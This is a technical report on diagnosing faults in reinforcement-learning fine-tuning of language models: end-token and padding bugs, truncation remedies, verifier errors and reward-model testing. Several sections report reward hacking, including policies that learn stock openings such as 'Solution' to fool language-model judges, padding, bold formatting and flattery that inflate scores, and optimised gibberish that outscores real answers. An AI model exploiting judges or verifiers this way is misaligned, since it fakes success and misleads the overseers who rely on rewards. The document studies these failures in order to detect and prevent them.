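Batches need padding, but GPT-2 has no official padding token, so many programs reuse the end token. Hugging Face advises against this. Supervised fine-tuning code leaves padding out of the loss, so if the two tokens share an id, it leaves out the end token as well. The model then gets no training on when to stop, and often continues its summary until it reaches the token limit.

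The mistake is in the fine-tuning code, but the symptom appears only when reinforcement learning starts and many completions hit the length limit. To test for it, an engineer can give the fine-tuned model a prompt followed by a complete human-written summary and check the probability of the end token at the next position. If that probability is close to zero for most examples, the model hasn't learned to stop, and a higher limit would only produce longer rambling. The fix is to add a padding token separate from the end token and repeat the fine-tuning.

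For a quicker hint, Hugging Face's TRL library logs the share of GRPO completions that hit the length limit and, separately, the lengths of those that ended with an end token. Suppose the limit is 4,096 tokens and 30% of completions reach it. If the finished completions run up to 4,000 tokens, the limit is probably cutting off ordinary long answers. If none of them is longer than 600 tokens, the completions that hit the limit are more likely to be stuck in a loop or missing their end token.

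A response can be incomplete because it reached the token limit or because the model produced an end token too early. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examined models that supervised fine-tuning had made less likely to finish their reasoning. In one case, 78.9% of responses to grade-school maths problems were incomplete because the model ended them too early; none had reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. On chemistry questions, under one kind of fine-tuning, 41.8% were incomplete, and nearly all of those had reached the limit. A higher limit might help with the chemistry but couldn't help with the maths, so the log needs to record why each completion stopped.

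### Scores that exist only at the end token

A missing end token causes another problem when a reward model scores the response. The reward model outputs a number at every token, but its training loss uses only the number at the end token, so the other numbers are not trained to be accurate scores.

Hugging Face lists a one-billion-parameter reward model's per-token outputs for a summary that ends "leave me alone?". The model outputs −4.63 at "leave", −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end token. Only the output at the end token is a score. If the token limit had cut the summary off after "leave", a program that reads the last position would have returned −4.63. The same program can give low scores to almost any truncated text, because the outputs before the end token are nearly always negative. The reward model would then appear to penalize long summaries.

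To fix this, the reproduction gives every completion without an end token a fixed score of −1. This score replaces a meaningless one and also encourages the policy to finish within the limit. Hugging Face suspects that OpenAI did the same, which would explain why OpenAI's summaries always ended properly and stayed under 48 tokens.

The rule predates the summariser. OpenAI's 2019 code, as Hugging Face describes it, looked for a period between tokens 16 and 24 of each completion, cut the text there and scored what remained. A completion with no period in that range received a score of −1. OpenAI wanted to make the samples easier for people to judge, and called the period a crude approximation to the end of a sentence. For example, the code might cut a completion containing "$3.50" at "$3.", and the reward model would then score text with an incomplete price.

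A fixed score of −1 works only if it is lower than the scores the policy usually gets. In one of Hugging Face's examples, a larger reward model gives −3.42 to the fine-tuned model's summary and −1.66 to the human-written one. A rambling completion without an end token would get −1, which is higher than both, so on prompts like this the rule rewards the policy for failing to stop. The TRL settings described at the start of this report avoid that by subtracting 1 from the score instead of replacing it, but the score they subtract from is still one of the by-products. Comparing the penalty with the actual distribution of scores before training can catch this problem.

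Sharing an id between padding and end tokens can also cause the score to be read from the wrong position. The reproduction's code finds the end token by locating the first padding token and stepping back by one. If the two tokens share an id, the first match is the end token itself, and stepping back lands on the last word. In the example above, the program would return 0.24 instead of 0.65. The search also has to begin after the prompt, because the trainer pads prompts on the left for generation.

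Padding side alone should barely affect a reward model's score. Hugging Face found an average difference of about 0.0005 between left and right padding with its 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. A much larger gap would point to a fault in the attention mask or in the position from which the code reads the score.

### Right answers that run out of tokens

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they give an answer, so a token limit that suits summaries will cut off many of their completions. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) limited a small Qwen3 model to 4,096 tokens on logic puzzles. Before training, the limit cut off 25% of its completions on easy puzzles and 90% on hard ones. If completions were independent, all eight completions in a group would hit the limit for about 43% of the hard puzzles. With every completion scored 0, those groups would look the same as groups for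 puzzles the model can't solve.

The policy may adapt to the limit, which hides the problem, as in the earlier summarisation example. *PAEC* (2026), a study of RLVR on maths, used a limit of 3,072 tokens. This cut off about a tenth of completions at the start of training and fewer later. An engineer should therefore check the truncation rate in the first steps.

Suppose GRPO samples eight completions to a maths problem. Three contain correct reasoning but hit the length limit before giving the answer, so the verifier scores them 0. Three are short and correct and score 1, and two are wrong and score 0. The group mean is 0.375. If we leave out the division by the standard deviation, each truncated completion has an advantage of −0.375, the same as the wrong ones. If the truncated completions had also scored 1, the mean would have been 0.75 and each of them would have had an advantage of +0.25.

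So the update makes the long, correct reasoning less likely. If the loss weights every token equally, longer completions have a larger effect on the update. For example, if the three cut-off completions have 4,000 tokens each and the two wrong ones have 500 each, 12,000 of the 13,000 tokens with a negative advantage belong to correct reasoning.

An engineer can't tell from the text alone whether the three completions would have reached the right answer, but can test this by letting the same policy continue them under a higher limit. If many finish correctly, the original limit caused the failures.

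### What each remedy encourages

The table shows how the common remedies change the advantages in this example.

| Treatment of the three long completions | Long, right | Short, right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0 | −0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| Score of −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Graded penalty, if they finish halfway through the penalty range | −0.06 | +0.44 | −0.56 |
| Out of the loss, but still in the group mean | No effect | +0.625 | −0.375 |
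| Out of the loss and the group mean | No effect | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Higher limit, if all three finish | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |

A fixed penalty of −1 for running past the length limit makes sense for summaries, where a text that does so is too long. For reasoning, the same penalty trains the policy to prefer a quick wrong answer to a long unfinished one, which is undesirable on hard problems.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, provides the best-known evidence on how to treat truncated completions. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on maths, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, and at first penalised truncated completions. They suspected that the penalty added noise, because sound reasoning could lose points just for being long. Leaving truncated completions out of the loss, which they call overlong filtering, raised accuracy on the AIME 2024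 maths competition from 30% to 36% and made training more stable.

They later added a graded penalty:

$$R_{\text{length}}(y)=\begin{cases}0, & |y|\le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}\\[4pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-|y|}{L_{\text{cache}}}, & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}}<|y|\le L_{\max}\\[4pt] -1, & |y|>L_{\max}\end{cases}$$

Here |y| is the completion's length, $L_{\max}$ is the hard limit of 20,480 tokens, and $L_{\text{cache}}$ is the last 4,096 of them. The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −0.5 at 18,432. The paper calls 16,384 the "expected maximum length", but using it as $L_{\max}$ would start the penalty at 12,288. Adding this penalty raised accuracy from 38% to 41%.

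With these settings, a right answer that finishes just before the limit gets about 0, well above the −1 for a short wrong answer, so the penalty encourages brevity without encouraging the policy to give up. It can still discourage correct reasoning. In the example above, where a wrong answer scores 0, a long right answer has a negative advantage once its penalty exceeds 0.4, because the short right answers raise the group mean.

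The gains in *DAPO* are encouraging but not conclusive. *DAPO* adds its changes one after another, so its results table doesn't show what the graded penalty would achieve without the earlier changes. The paper tests on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, and averaging over 32 attempts doesn't remove the variation between training runs.

*VL Norm* (2025) later tested both remedies on CountDown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and neither helped. Filtering produced the longest completions and the graded penalty the shortest. The paper was promoting its own method, which did better, but the effect on length is consistent with the incentives. Once filtering removes truncated completions from the loss, nothing discourages the policy from running past the length limit. A completion heading for a wrong answer even avoids a negative advantage by not finishing.

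*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that, with coding models, leaving out all truncated completions made performance rise quickly and then decline, while completions grew towards the length limit. Leaving out only 30% of them lengthened completions almost as fast. The most stable option was to leave out a truncated completion only if it was neither wrong nor repetitive.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in RLVR scoring, cites a study in which filtering out truncated completions helped at short length limits but not at long ones. This is probably because a short limit cuts off a lot of good reasoning, while completions that reach a long limit are mostly loops, which deserve a penalty. If so, an engineer should read some truncated completions before choosing a remedy. Filtering can also hide the loops from the metrics. When it is on, TRL leaves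 truncated completions out of its entropy measure, so the entropy curve may look stable while part of the batch is gibberish.

Raising the limit is the only remedy that gives long correct answers the credit they deserve. It uses more compute and can slow early progress, as it did in Khatri and colleagues' runs. When enough compute is available, it makes sense to raise the limit until few correct completions reach it, and then apply a mild graded penalty to the rest.

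### Tokens that change on the way to the trainer

Some training systems pass completions to the trainer as text. The trainer then has to encode the text again, and it may not get the same tokens back. In Qwen2.5's vocabulary, for example, "The" is one token, but "T" and "he" are also separate tokens. If the policy samples "T" and then "he", the trainer encodes the resulting text as the single token "The". The reward is the same, but the trainer adjusts the probability of a token that the policy never sampled.

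Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often decoding and re-encoding a completion changes its tokens, and how much this matters. They tested 2,048 completions from each of four models on addition and on grade-school maths. For Qwen2.5-0.5B on the maths problems, about 4% to 5% of completions changed. In every other case, at most 0.4% did. The changed completions differed in only 2.6 tokens on average, so at most 0.08% of all tokens changed.

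To measure the effect, the researchers split tokens and compared the resulting update with the original one. Splitting one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as replacing the entire batch with different data. Splits near the start of a completion mattered more than splits near the end. The shifts also tended to point in the same direction from batch to batch, so they might add up over a run, although the researchers compared directions only within single checkpoints.

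That sensitivity was measured at splitting rates of 3% of tokens or more, and 3% is almost forty times the highest rate that occurred naturally. They also trained pairs of models on saved completions, splitting 10% of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model with the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs, by an average of 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. Re-encoding is therefore unlikely to explain a failed run on ordinary single-turn problems.

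Agents are at greater risk because their software may rewrite the text as well. Each time a model calls a tool, the system may parse the call, store it and rewrite it for the next turn. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a paper on training such agents, notes that this can change spaces, delimiters or the structure of JSON. In Dong and Qin's test cases, reapplying a chat template preserved the text in two of six, and rewriting a tool call preserved it in none of nine. They constructed those cases by hand, so the figures don't show how often the fault occurs in practice.

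*T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, defines token drift as any case in which decoding token ids and encoding the result doesn't return the same ids. An engineer can check for drift by decoding and re-encoding saved completions and counting the differences. A completion that the length limit cut off in the middle of a multi-byte character, such as an emoji, may also fail this test, so it is best to count those separately.

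The importance weights that correct for a mismatch between engines don't solve this problem, because they compare two probabilities for the *same* token, and here the tokens differ. The better solution is never to re-encode. *ProRL Agent* (2026) passes the sampled ids and their log-probabilities unchanged from the generation engine to the trainer, and encodes only new messages such as tool results. *Polar* (2026) does much the same for agents that run inside other people's software, and trains only on tokens that the policy sampled.

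### Right answers that the extractor rejects

Just before scoring a response, a rule-based checker finds the final answer in the text and compares it with the stored one. This works well when both have the same form, but it can reject a right answer written differently. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a probability question whose stored answer was 448/15625. The model answered 0.028672, which is equal, but the checker required a fraction and gave no reward. Among 500 maths problems, the rule-based checker rejected 52 right answers and accepted no wrong ones.

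Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, collected 226,000 completions that contained a boxed answer and that Prime Verifier, a widely used checker, had marked wrong. Two language models judged them again and agreed that about 87,000 (38.5%) were right. The researchers read 200 of these and disagreed with only one. The most common causes of the checker's mistakes were words in the answer, formatting such as missing spaces, and notation such as an interval in place of an inequality. The 38.5% is a share of the *rejected* completions, so the error rate over all completions was lower.

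Xu and colleagues checked completions during training and found that the verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of them on average. Early in training, it accepted no completions for 50% of prompts, though only 35% had no correct completion. A developer who saw only the 50% figure might conclude that the dataset was too hard. Verma's guide to failed runs lists the extractor among the first things to check when the reward stays at zero.

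Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers. An answer that passed was almost certainly right, but the checkers recognised only 86% of right answers on average, and 78% on one harder dataset. They recognised a smaller share of right answers from stronger models, because the problems that only strong models solve tend to have more complicated answers.

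These errors can create a training signal where there should be none. Suppose the policy always solves a problem, and the checker rejects 14% of right answers at random. A group of eight would then contain at least one rejection about 70% of the time, and the update would favour the accepted format over the rejected one. The real share is probably lower, because errors cluster by problem. Some of this is harmless, since the policy only learns to write "1/2" instead of "0.5", but part of an early rise in reward may come from formatting rather than better maths.

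The choice of checker and settings can greatly affect the results. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same equivalent answers. They also cite evidence that the extraction method alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. Scores from two runs with different extractors are therefore comparable only after the engineer rescores both sets of completions with the same extractor.

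*Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a good way to test an extractor without anyone judging the answers. The audit rewrites the stored answer without changing its meaning, such as by turning a fraction into an equal decimal, so any rejection is an error. Changing the meaning instead tests whether wrong answers are accepted. The audit counts crashes separately, because a checker that crashes on a wrong answer hasn't correctly rejected it.

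Once an engineer knows which forms fail, the simplest repair is to add rules for them. Another repair is to have a language model recheck rejected answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that this raised average accuracy after training from 55.0% to 57.3% and increased training time by about 26%. But a language model used as the checker on the 500 maths problems above accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 right ones. Huang and colleagues also found that policies learned to get wrong answers accepted by some of these model checkers during training.

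*DAPO* avoided most of the difficulty by changing the questions. If an answer had the form (a + √b)/c, a language model rewrote the problem to ask for a + b + c, so every stored answer was an integer. Integers are easy to extract and compare, but some wrong answers pass. If the right answer is (1 + √5)/2, the sum is 8, and a policy that arrives at 2 + √5 also gets 8.

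## Testing the reward model with extreme examples

When bad text earns high rewards, scoring a few completions written by hand can show whether the reward model is at fault. For the sentiment check that Hugging Face recommends, "I loved this film" and "I hated this film" take a few seconds to write, and the first is clearly more positive. If the reward model scores the second higher, more training will make the policy worse.

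The good completion should score much higher than the bad one, and this margin matters more than the scores themselves. Under the pairwise loss described at the start of this report, a margin of 3 means the reward model gives the good completion a 95% chance of being preferred, while a margin of 0.2 means only 55%. These percentages hold only if nothing rescales the scores afterwards.

Raw scores from different reward models are not comparable. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the same one-word answers to the same question. The average score was −30.4 in one model and +16.6 in another. The standard deviation was about 3.5 in one model and 0.2 in another, so a 0.5-point gap between two answers would be tiny in the first and large in the second.

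Even retraining the same reward model with a different random seed can shift its scores up or down. When Hugging Face trained a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model with four random seeds, the average score varied between seeds by about 2.4 points (one standard deviation), more than the 1.4 points by which scores varied within a typical seed. OpenAI corrected for this by shifting the scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero, and Hugging Face did the same in its reproduction of OpenAI's work.

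### A ladder for one prompt

Scoring two completions with the reward model can reveal a reversed sign but not much else. Scoring five, ranging from a good answer to nonsense, can also suggest where a fault is. The example below uses a Reddit post from the summarisation dataset, in which a 22-year-old who lives with his girlfriend of five years has developed feelings for a friend and wants those feelings to stop.

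| Completion | Example | What a wrong position suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | "I live with my girlfriend of five years but have fallen for a friend. How do I make it stop?" | At the bottom: a reversed sign, or swapped labels in the preference data |
| Good answer with an error | The same, but the girlfriend has fallen for a friend | Level with the good answer: the reward model judges fluency without checking the facts |
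| Off-topic answer | An accurate summary of the post about the loud television | Near the top: the prompt is missing or incomplete, or the reward model mostly ignores it |
| Empty string | Only the end token | Near the top: the code reads the score at the wrong position, or a default score is too high |
| Repeated token | "the the the the", then the end token | Near the top: a fault in the mask, or text unlike anything in the preference data |

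If all five get the same score, the completion probably isn't reaching the scorer at all.

Some of these explanations are easy to tell apart. If the off-topic answer scores well, an engineer can score it again under the post it summarises. Identical scores mean the prompt has no effect, which suggests a bug in the code. A small rise means the reward model receives the prompt but makes little use of it. An error that doesn't lower the score is harder to trace. The reward model may be unable to detect it, as with the flawed television summary that scored almost the same as the human-written one.

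Every completion in the ladder needs an end token, because the reward model's output is a valid score only at that token. In Hugging Face's example of the post about the friend, the policy's summary scored 2.87 and the pretrained model's repetitive rambling scored −6.72. The rambling has no end token, so −6.72 isn't a valid score, and the order could be right by accident.

The order of the bottom two completions doesn't matter, as long as both score well below the good answer. Reward models seem to be less reliable at the bottom anyway. Christian and colleagues compared reward models' rankings of thousands of people, things and concepts with rankings by internet users. The rank correlation was only 0.19 among the users' top 100 items and 0.08 among their bottom 100.

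Harmless prompts work best for this test. If a prompt asks for help with a crime, an empty string may rightly score higher than a fluent answer.

Some bad answers are more plausible than those in the table. An audit in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses responses that discuss the method but never give a final answer, sound authoritative but address something else, or are confidently wrong. These are worth adding to a ladder because a trained policy is much more likely to write them than to repeat "the".

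Testing one prompt is not enough to tell a bug in the code from a weakness in the reward model. A bug tends to put the scores in the wrong order in the same way on every prompt, while a weakness does so only on some. Scoring five responses of graded quality for each of 30 training prompts would usually show the difference, and scoring 150 short texts takes very little time.

### Scoring the ladder through the training code

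Scoring the ladder in a notebook tests the reward model but skips the code that formats the prompt, cuts the completion, combines the rewards and calculates the advantages. In OpenAI's reversed-sign run, the reward model could have ranked every example correctly, because the reversal happened later in the code.

A better test is to pass the five completions to the trainer as if the policy had sampled them for one prompt. Suppose their raw scores, from best to worst, are 3, 1, −2, −4 and −5. The mean is −1.4 and the standard deviation is 3.0, so GRPO should give them advantages of +1.46, +0.80, −0.20, −0.86 and −1.20. If the best completion has an advantage of −1.46 instead, the sign has flipped somewhere between the reward model and the advantage, and printing the value after each step shows where.

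This also catches faults that don't flip the reward's sign. If the code clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the first two completions both get 1 and the other three get −1. The factual error then has no effect on the reward, even though the reward model had given a lower score because of it.

The sign could still be wrong in the loss. To check this, an engineer can take one very small gradient step on the ladder alone, then multiply each completion's change in log-probability by its advantage and add up the results. The total should be positive. A single bad completion may still become more likely, because all five share the same weights and the flawed summary has most of its words in common with the good one. (The sum should use the same weights as the loss if the loss gives some completions or tokens more weight.)

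Testing the whole path also prevents false alarms. If the reward model's training data had swapped labels and an earlier engineer corrected for this with a minus sign in the trainer, the reward model would fail a test on its own even though the training run was fine. Correcting the reward model without removing the minus sign would then reverse the reward and break the run.

### Single tokens and stock openings

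During training, a policy tries far more completions than anyone would write by hand, so it is worth also testing the reward model on simple tricks the policy might find. The shortest is a single token. Christian and colleagues asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each reward model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 models and 256,000 for Gemma models.

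The highest-scoring words were mostly sensible. A two-billion-parameter model put "LOVE", "wonder" and "HOPE" near the top, while a three-billion-parameter model from the same developer scored "freedom" highly. The models differed more in their lowest scores. The larger model gave these mainly to fragments of computer code, which are bad answers. The smaller model gave them to words about violence, but also to slurs and ordinary terms for minority groups. The researchers suspect that these terms appear disproportionately often in the rejected examples of the preference data. Testing with answers that range from good to nonsensical wouldn't reveal this problem, so a developer who wants to detect it needs sentences that are identical except for the group they mention.

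Common words also tended to get higher scores than rare ones. When the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question.

They also asked for the *worst* thing ever. Negative words then scored higher, as they should, but noncommittal answers such as "depends" scored well on both questions. Asking a question and its opposite is a useful addition to the ladder, because a reward model that gives cheerful words high scores whatever the question would pass the first and fail the second.

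Stock openings caused a more dramatic failure in reward systems that use a language model as the judge. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) were training a policy on questions with known answers. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was given the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and output yes or no. The run collapsed because the policy learned to write only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct. Completions shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL rose sharply.

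The researchers then tested ten such responses on five sets of questions. The responses included a blank space, a full stop and the word for "solution" in three other languages. None of them contained an answer, so every "yes" from a judge was an error. The table compares the error rates with each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary right and wrong answers.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Empty responses accepted, on average | Worst combination of response and dataset |
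|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |

Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o have almost the same accuracy, but one accepts empty responses more than four times as often as the other. Newer judges may well be better at rejecting them, but we couldn't tell that from their accuracy.

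A policy earns more reward from a stock opening than from trying to solve the problem when the judge accepts the opening more often than the policy finds the right answer. On problems from AIME, a hard maths competition, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Solution" 90.9% of the time. A policy that solves 20% of these problems would earn an average reward of about 0.2 by trying to solve them and 0.91 by answering "Solution". The same policy would have little to gain from the opening on easy problems that it nearly always solves. The collapse may therefore appear only after a switch to a harder dataset, which makes the dataset look like the cause.

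Obvious fixes don't always work. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average error to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's error on grade-school maths from 87.6% to zero, but its error on open-ended reasoning questions fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

Training the judge on examples of the failure worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these sentences as incorrect answers and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. A seven-billion-parameter judge trained on this mixture accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and still reached 94.5% on VerifyBench. The added examples didn't include any of the ten test responses, so the judge had learned more than a list of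 phrases to reject.

### Length, formatting and flattery

Other tricks, such as padding, raise the score of a real answer without improving it. Padding is harder to test because a longer answer is sometimes better, so the comparison has to add length and nothing else, for example by restating each sentence in more words. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses a language model to do this automatically, and also makes test cases by putting harmful words in capitals or repeating them.

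The size of the effect matters as much as its existence. Suppose a factual error lowers the score by 0.6 points and 100 words of padding raise it by 0.8. A padded wrong answer then scores higher than a short correct one, and a policy that can pad more easily than it can check facts will learn to pad. Testing lengths that the preference data didn't cover is also useful. The longest summary in the Reddit dataset had 169 tokens, so nobody knows in advance how its reward models would score one with 500.

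Formatting can have a surprisingly large effect on the score. In Christian and colleagues' two-billion-parameter model, the plain answer "LOVE" scored 4.56. A search over short strings found that "** LOVE **", with the asterisks that mark bold text, scored 9.05. This is one word in one model, but there is no obvious reason why the asterisks should add about as much to the score as the word itself. A longer search found an ungrammatical string about "authentic Love" that ended "Cheers friend!" and scored 9.68.

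In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) insert an unrelated sentence at the start, middle or end of a good response and count any increase in the score as a failure. Nobody has to judge the result, because a random sentence from Wikipedia can't improve an answer about something else. An engineer can run the same test with flattery such as "What a thoughtful question!" or with a row of emojis, though some developers may want to reward a little politeness.

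Tamber and colleagues also make small edits to rejected responses, such as swapping letters or words, and search for a version that the reward model scores above the chosen response. They try up to 256 edited versions at each of up to 512 steps, and warn that a weaker search can make a reward model look more robust than it is. They report that using reward models trained to resist several kinds of alteration in RLHF led to less reward hacking (exploitation of the reward model's errors).

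A hand-written ladder is a very weak search by this standard, and *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it can miss. The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on a leading reward-model benchmark. Reference answers from GPT-5 scored 17.5 on average and random tokens scored −3.4, so the reward model would have passed a test with random gibberish by about 21 points. The researchers then used GRPO to search for gibberish that the reward model would score highly. The better of their two methods produced nonsense with an average score of 43.8, and all 800 samples outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt.

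An ordinary policy is unlikely to find this gibberish. The researchers scrambled the attacking model's vocabulary so that its normal sentences came out as nonsense, and they turned off the KL penalty. If they had left it on, the penalty would usually have exceeded the gain in reward. If a policy gave each of 2,000 gibberish tokens a log-probability 5 higher than the reference model does, the KL estimate would be 10,000 and the penalty 500 points at a β of 0.05, compared with a gain of 26. Still, a low score for random tokens is very weak evidence of how the reward model would score the most effective nonsense. When reading samples turns up a new trick, such as the summaries with no spaces between words, the engineer can add it to the ladder and rerun the test on every later reward model.

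### Known right and wrong answers for a verifier

With a verifier, the test is simpler because the correct scores are known exactly. The previous section tested whether a verifier accepts right answers in different forms. Wrong answers need the same attention. For a maths problem whose answer is 12, the set might look like this:

| Completion | Correct score | If the score is wrong |
|---|---|---|
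| Sound working, 12 in a box | 1 | The extractor or the stored answer is faulty |
| The same working, 13 in the box | 0 | The verifier may be comparing the wrong text |
| Sound working with no final answer | 0 | The extractor picks up any number it finds |
| Both 12 and 13 in boxes | 0 | The policy can guess several times |
| "Solution" | 0 | A language-model judge accepts stock openings |
| Empty string | 0 | A crash or a missing answer counts as a pass |

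The correct score for the fourth case depends on the verifier's rules. Some verifiers are designed to read only the last box, in which case the score should depend on which of the two answers comes last.

A quick test on a larger scale is to compare each completion with the stored answer to the *next* problem. Nearly all of them should fail, except the few where both problems have the same small integer as their answer. If a third of the completions pass, the verifier is far too lenient. For programming tasks, an equivalent test is to submit a program that returns a constant or solves a different problem.

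Rule-based verifiers tend to reject correct answers, while language-model judges tend to accept completions that contain no answer. Math-Verify, a popular rule-based checker, reached only 67% on VerifyBench, far below the judges in the table above, but a rule that finds no answer in "Solution" will reject it. The repair described earlier, in which a language model rechecks whatever the rules reject, would then send that completion to the judge, which may mark it correct. To prevent this, the code can send a completion to the judge only if the extractor found an answer in it.

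### What held-out accuracy shows

Held-out accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the percentage of preference pairs not used in training for which the model scores the preferred completion higher. Random guessing would give 50%. Accuracy well below that suggests swapped labels, since a model with 37% accuracy would have 63% if the sign of its scores were reversed.

A reward model's overall accuracy can hide large differences between parts of the data. Hugging Face's one-billion-parameter reward model had an overall accuracy of 63%, but across the numbered batches of Reddit comparisons, its accuracy was 51% on batch 11 and 77% on batch 13. The four seeds gave almost the same result on batch 11, so an unlucky run doesn't explain the low score. The labels in that batch weren't random either, because a model with 6.9 billion parameters reached 65% on it. A policy trained on prompts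 like those in batch 11 would get almost no useful signal from the smaller model.

The validation data also differed from the training data. They included comparisons of summaries from 241 pairs of sources (for example, two models), while the training data covered 47 pairs. This makes the test harder but more relevant, because the policy's summaries will also come to differ from those in the training data.

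Comparing a reward model's preferences with another model's can reveal problems that are hard to see from accuracy alone. The one-billion-parameter reward model agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger ones. At the one-billion-parameter size, two policies learned to run their words together. Accuracy differed only modestly, at 63% for the one-billion-parameter reward model and 67% for the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

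Accuracy also depends on how clear the comparison is. Labellers recorded a confidence from 1 to 9, and the largest reward model was right about 80% of the time at 1 and 77% at 9, but only 58% to 59% at 4 and 6. The high accuracy at the lowest confidence puzzled Hugging Face. The scale probably runs from a strong preference for one summary to a strong preference for the other. The results include no 5, which would then mean no preference. If so, the reward model is fairly good when one summary is clearly better and not much better than guessing when they are close.

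Measuring accuracy on held-out pairs and testing with extreme examples catch different faults. Held-out pairs contain ordinary text, so a reward model can score well on them and still reward asterisks too much. A ladder of increasingly extreme examples can expose that fault, but it is a poor test of accuracy on ordinary pairs.

### Whether benchmark scores predict training results

An engineer who downloads a reward model may have no held-out data and rely on a public benchmark instead. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, maths and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. The highest average in the paper is 84.1%, from the same Skywork model that scored optimised gibberish above GPT-5's responses.

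Some of its tasks would fit well in a ladder. One group adds an instruction that a program can check, such as answering without the letter "u". The correct ranking is clear, yet the Skywork model was right only 66% of the time and many other leading models around 40%. Another group uses prompts with several right answers. If the prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", every rainbow colour should outscore every wrong answer, and the gap between the worst right answer and the best wrong one should be larger than the spread among the right ones. If "red" scores 5, "green" 2 and "brown" 1, the order is correct, but the policy gains more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than from "brown" to "green".

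A reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance much better in some uses than in others. In best-of-N sampling, a fixed policy generates several completions and the reward model selects one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 completions per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and performance on other tasks.

With PPO, benchmark scores were only weakly related to training results across 17 policies, each trained with a different reward model. Low-scoring reward models gave poor results, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all did about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse, because they came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different kinds of prompts. An older study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found a negative correlation between scores on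 the first RewardBench and training results among the top models.

Part of the reason is probably that best-of-N doesn't change the policy, so the reward model only scores ordinary text, whereas PPO keeps pushing the policy towards whatever scores highest. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs, which would hide cases where a reward model worked well at first and then made the policy worse.

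A low score is a good reason to reject a reward model, but a reward model with a high score can still be the problem. If training with a top-ranked reward model doesn't improve the policy, a useful check is whether the two share a base model. Malik and colleagues advise applying the training recipe of a high-ranking reward model to one's own base model, which takes more work than downloading the finished reward model.

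### Telling similar completions apart

A reward model that passes every ladder may still be useless for the comparisons made in training. There, the policy writes eight summaries of the same post, most of them fluent and on topic, and the reward model has to score the slightly better ones higher. This is harder than scoring a good summary above "the the the the".

Suppose the reward model's score for each completion has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The model will practically never rank an off-topic summary above a good one that should score 8 points higher, but it will correctly rank two of the policy's summaries about 64% of the time if their scores should differ by 0.5 points. This reward model would pass thousands of ladders, yet its held-out accuracy would be roughly that of Hugging Face's smallest reward model.

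GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the standard deviation. Eight nearly identical summaries whose scores differ by a few hundredths of a point get advantages as large as those of the ladder, even if the differences are just noise.

A closer test should therefore use the policy's own completions. An engineer can take a correct completion and change a single name, number or "not", producing two very similar texts, one of which is clearly better. A few hundred of these pairs would show how often the reward model scores the incorrect version lower in the kind of text it will have to score. Clarity and tone are harder to edit this way than facts, so a person has to judge them by comparing real samples without seeing the scores. Careful readers often disagree, so a reward model whose ranking sometimes differs from one reader's isn't necessarily wrong.

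The policy's completions also change during training, so a reward model that could tell them apart at the start may not be able to later. Repeating the test every few hundred steps, with completions from the latest checkpoint, would show when that happens.

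## Checking whether the prompt dominates the reward

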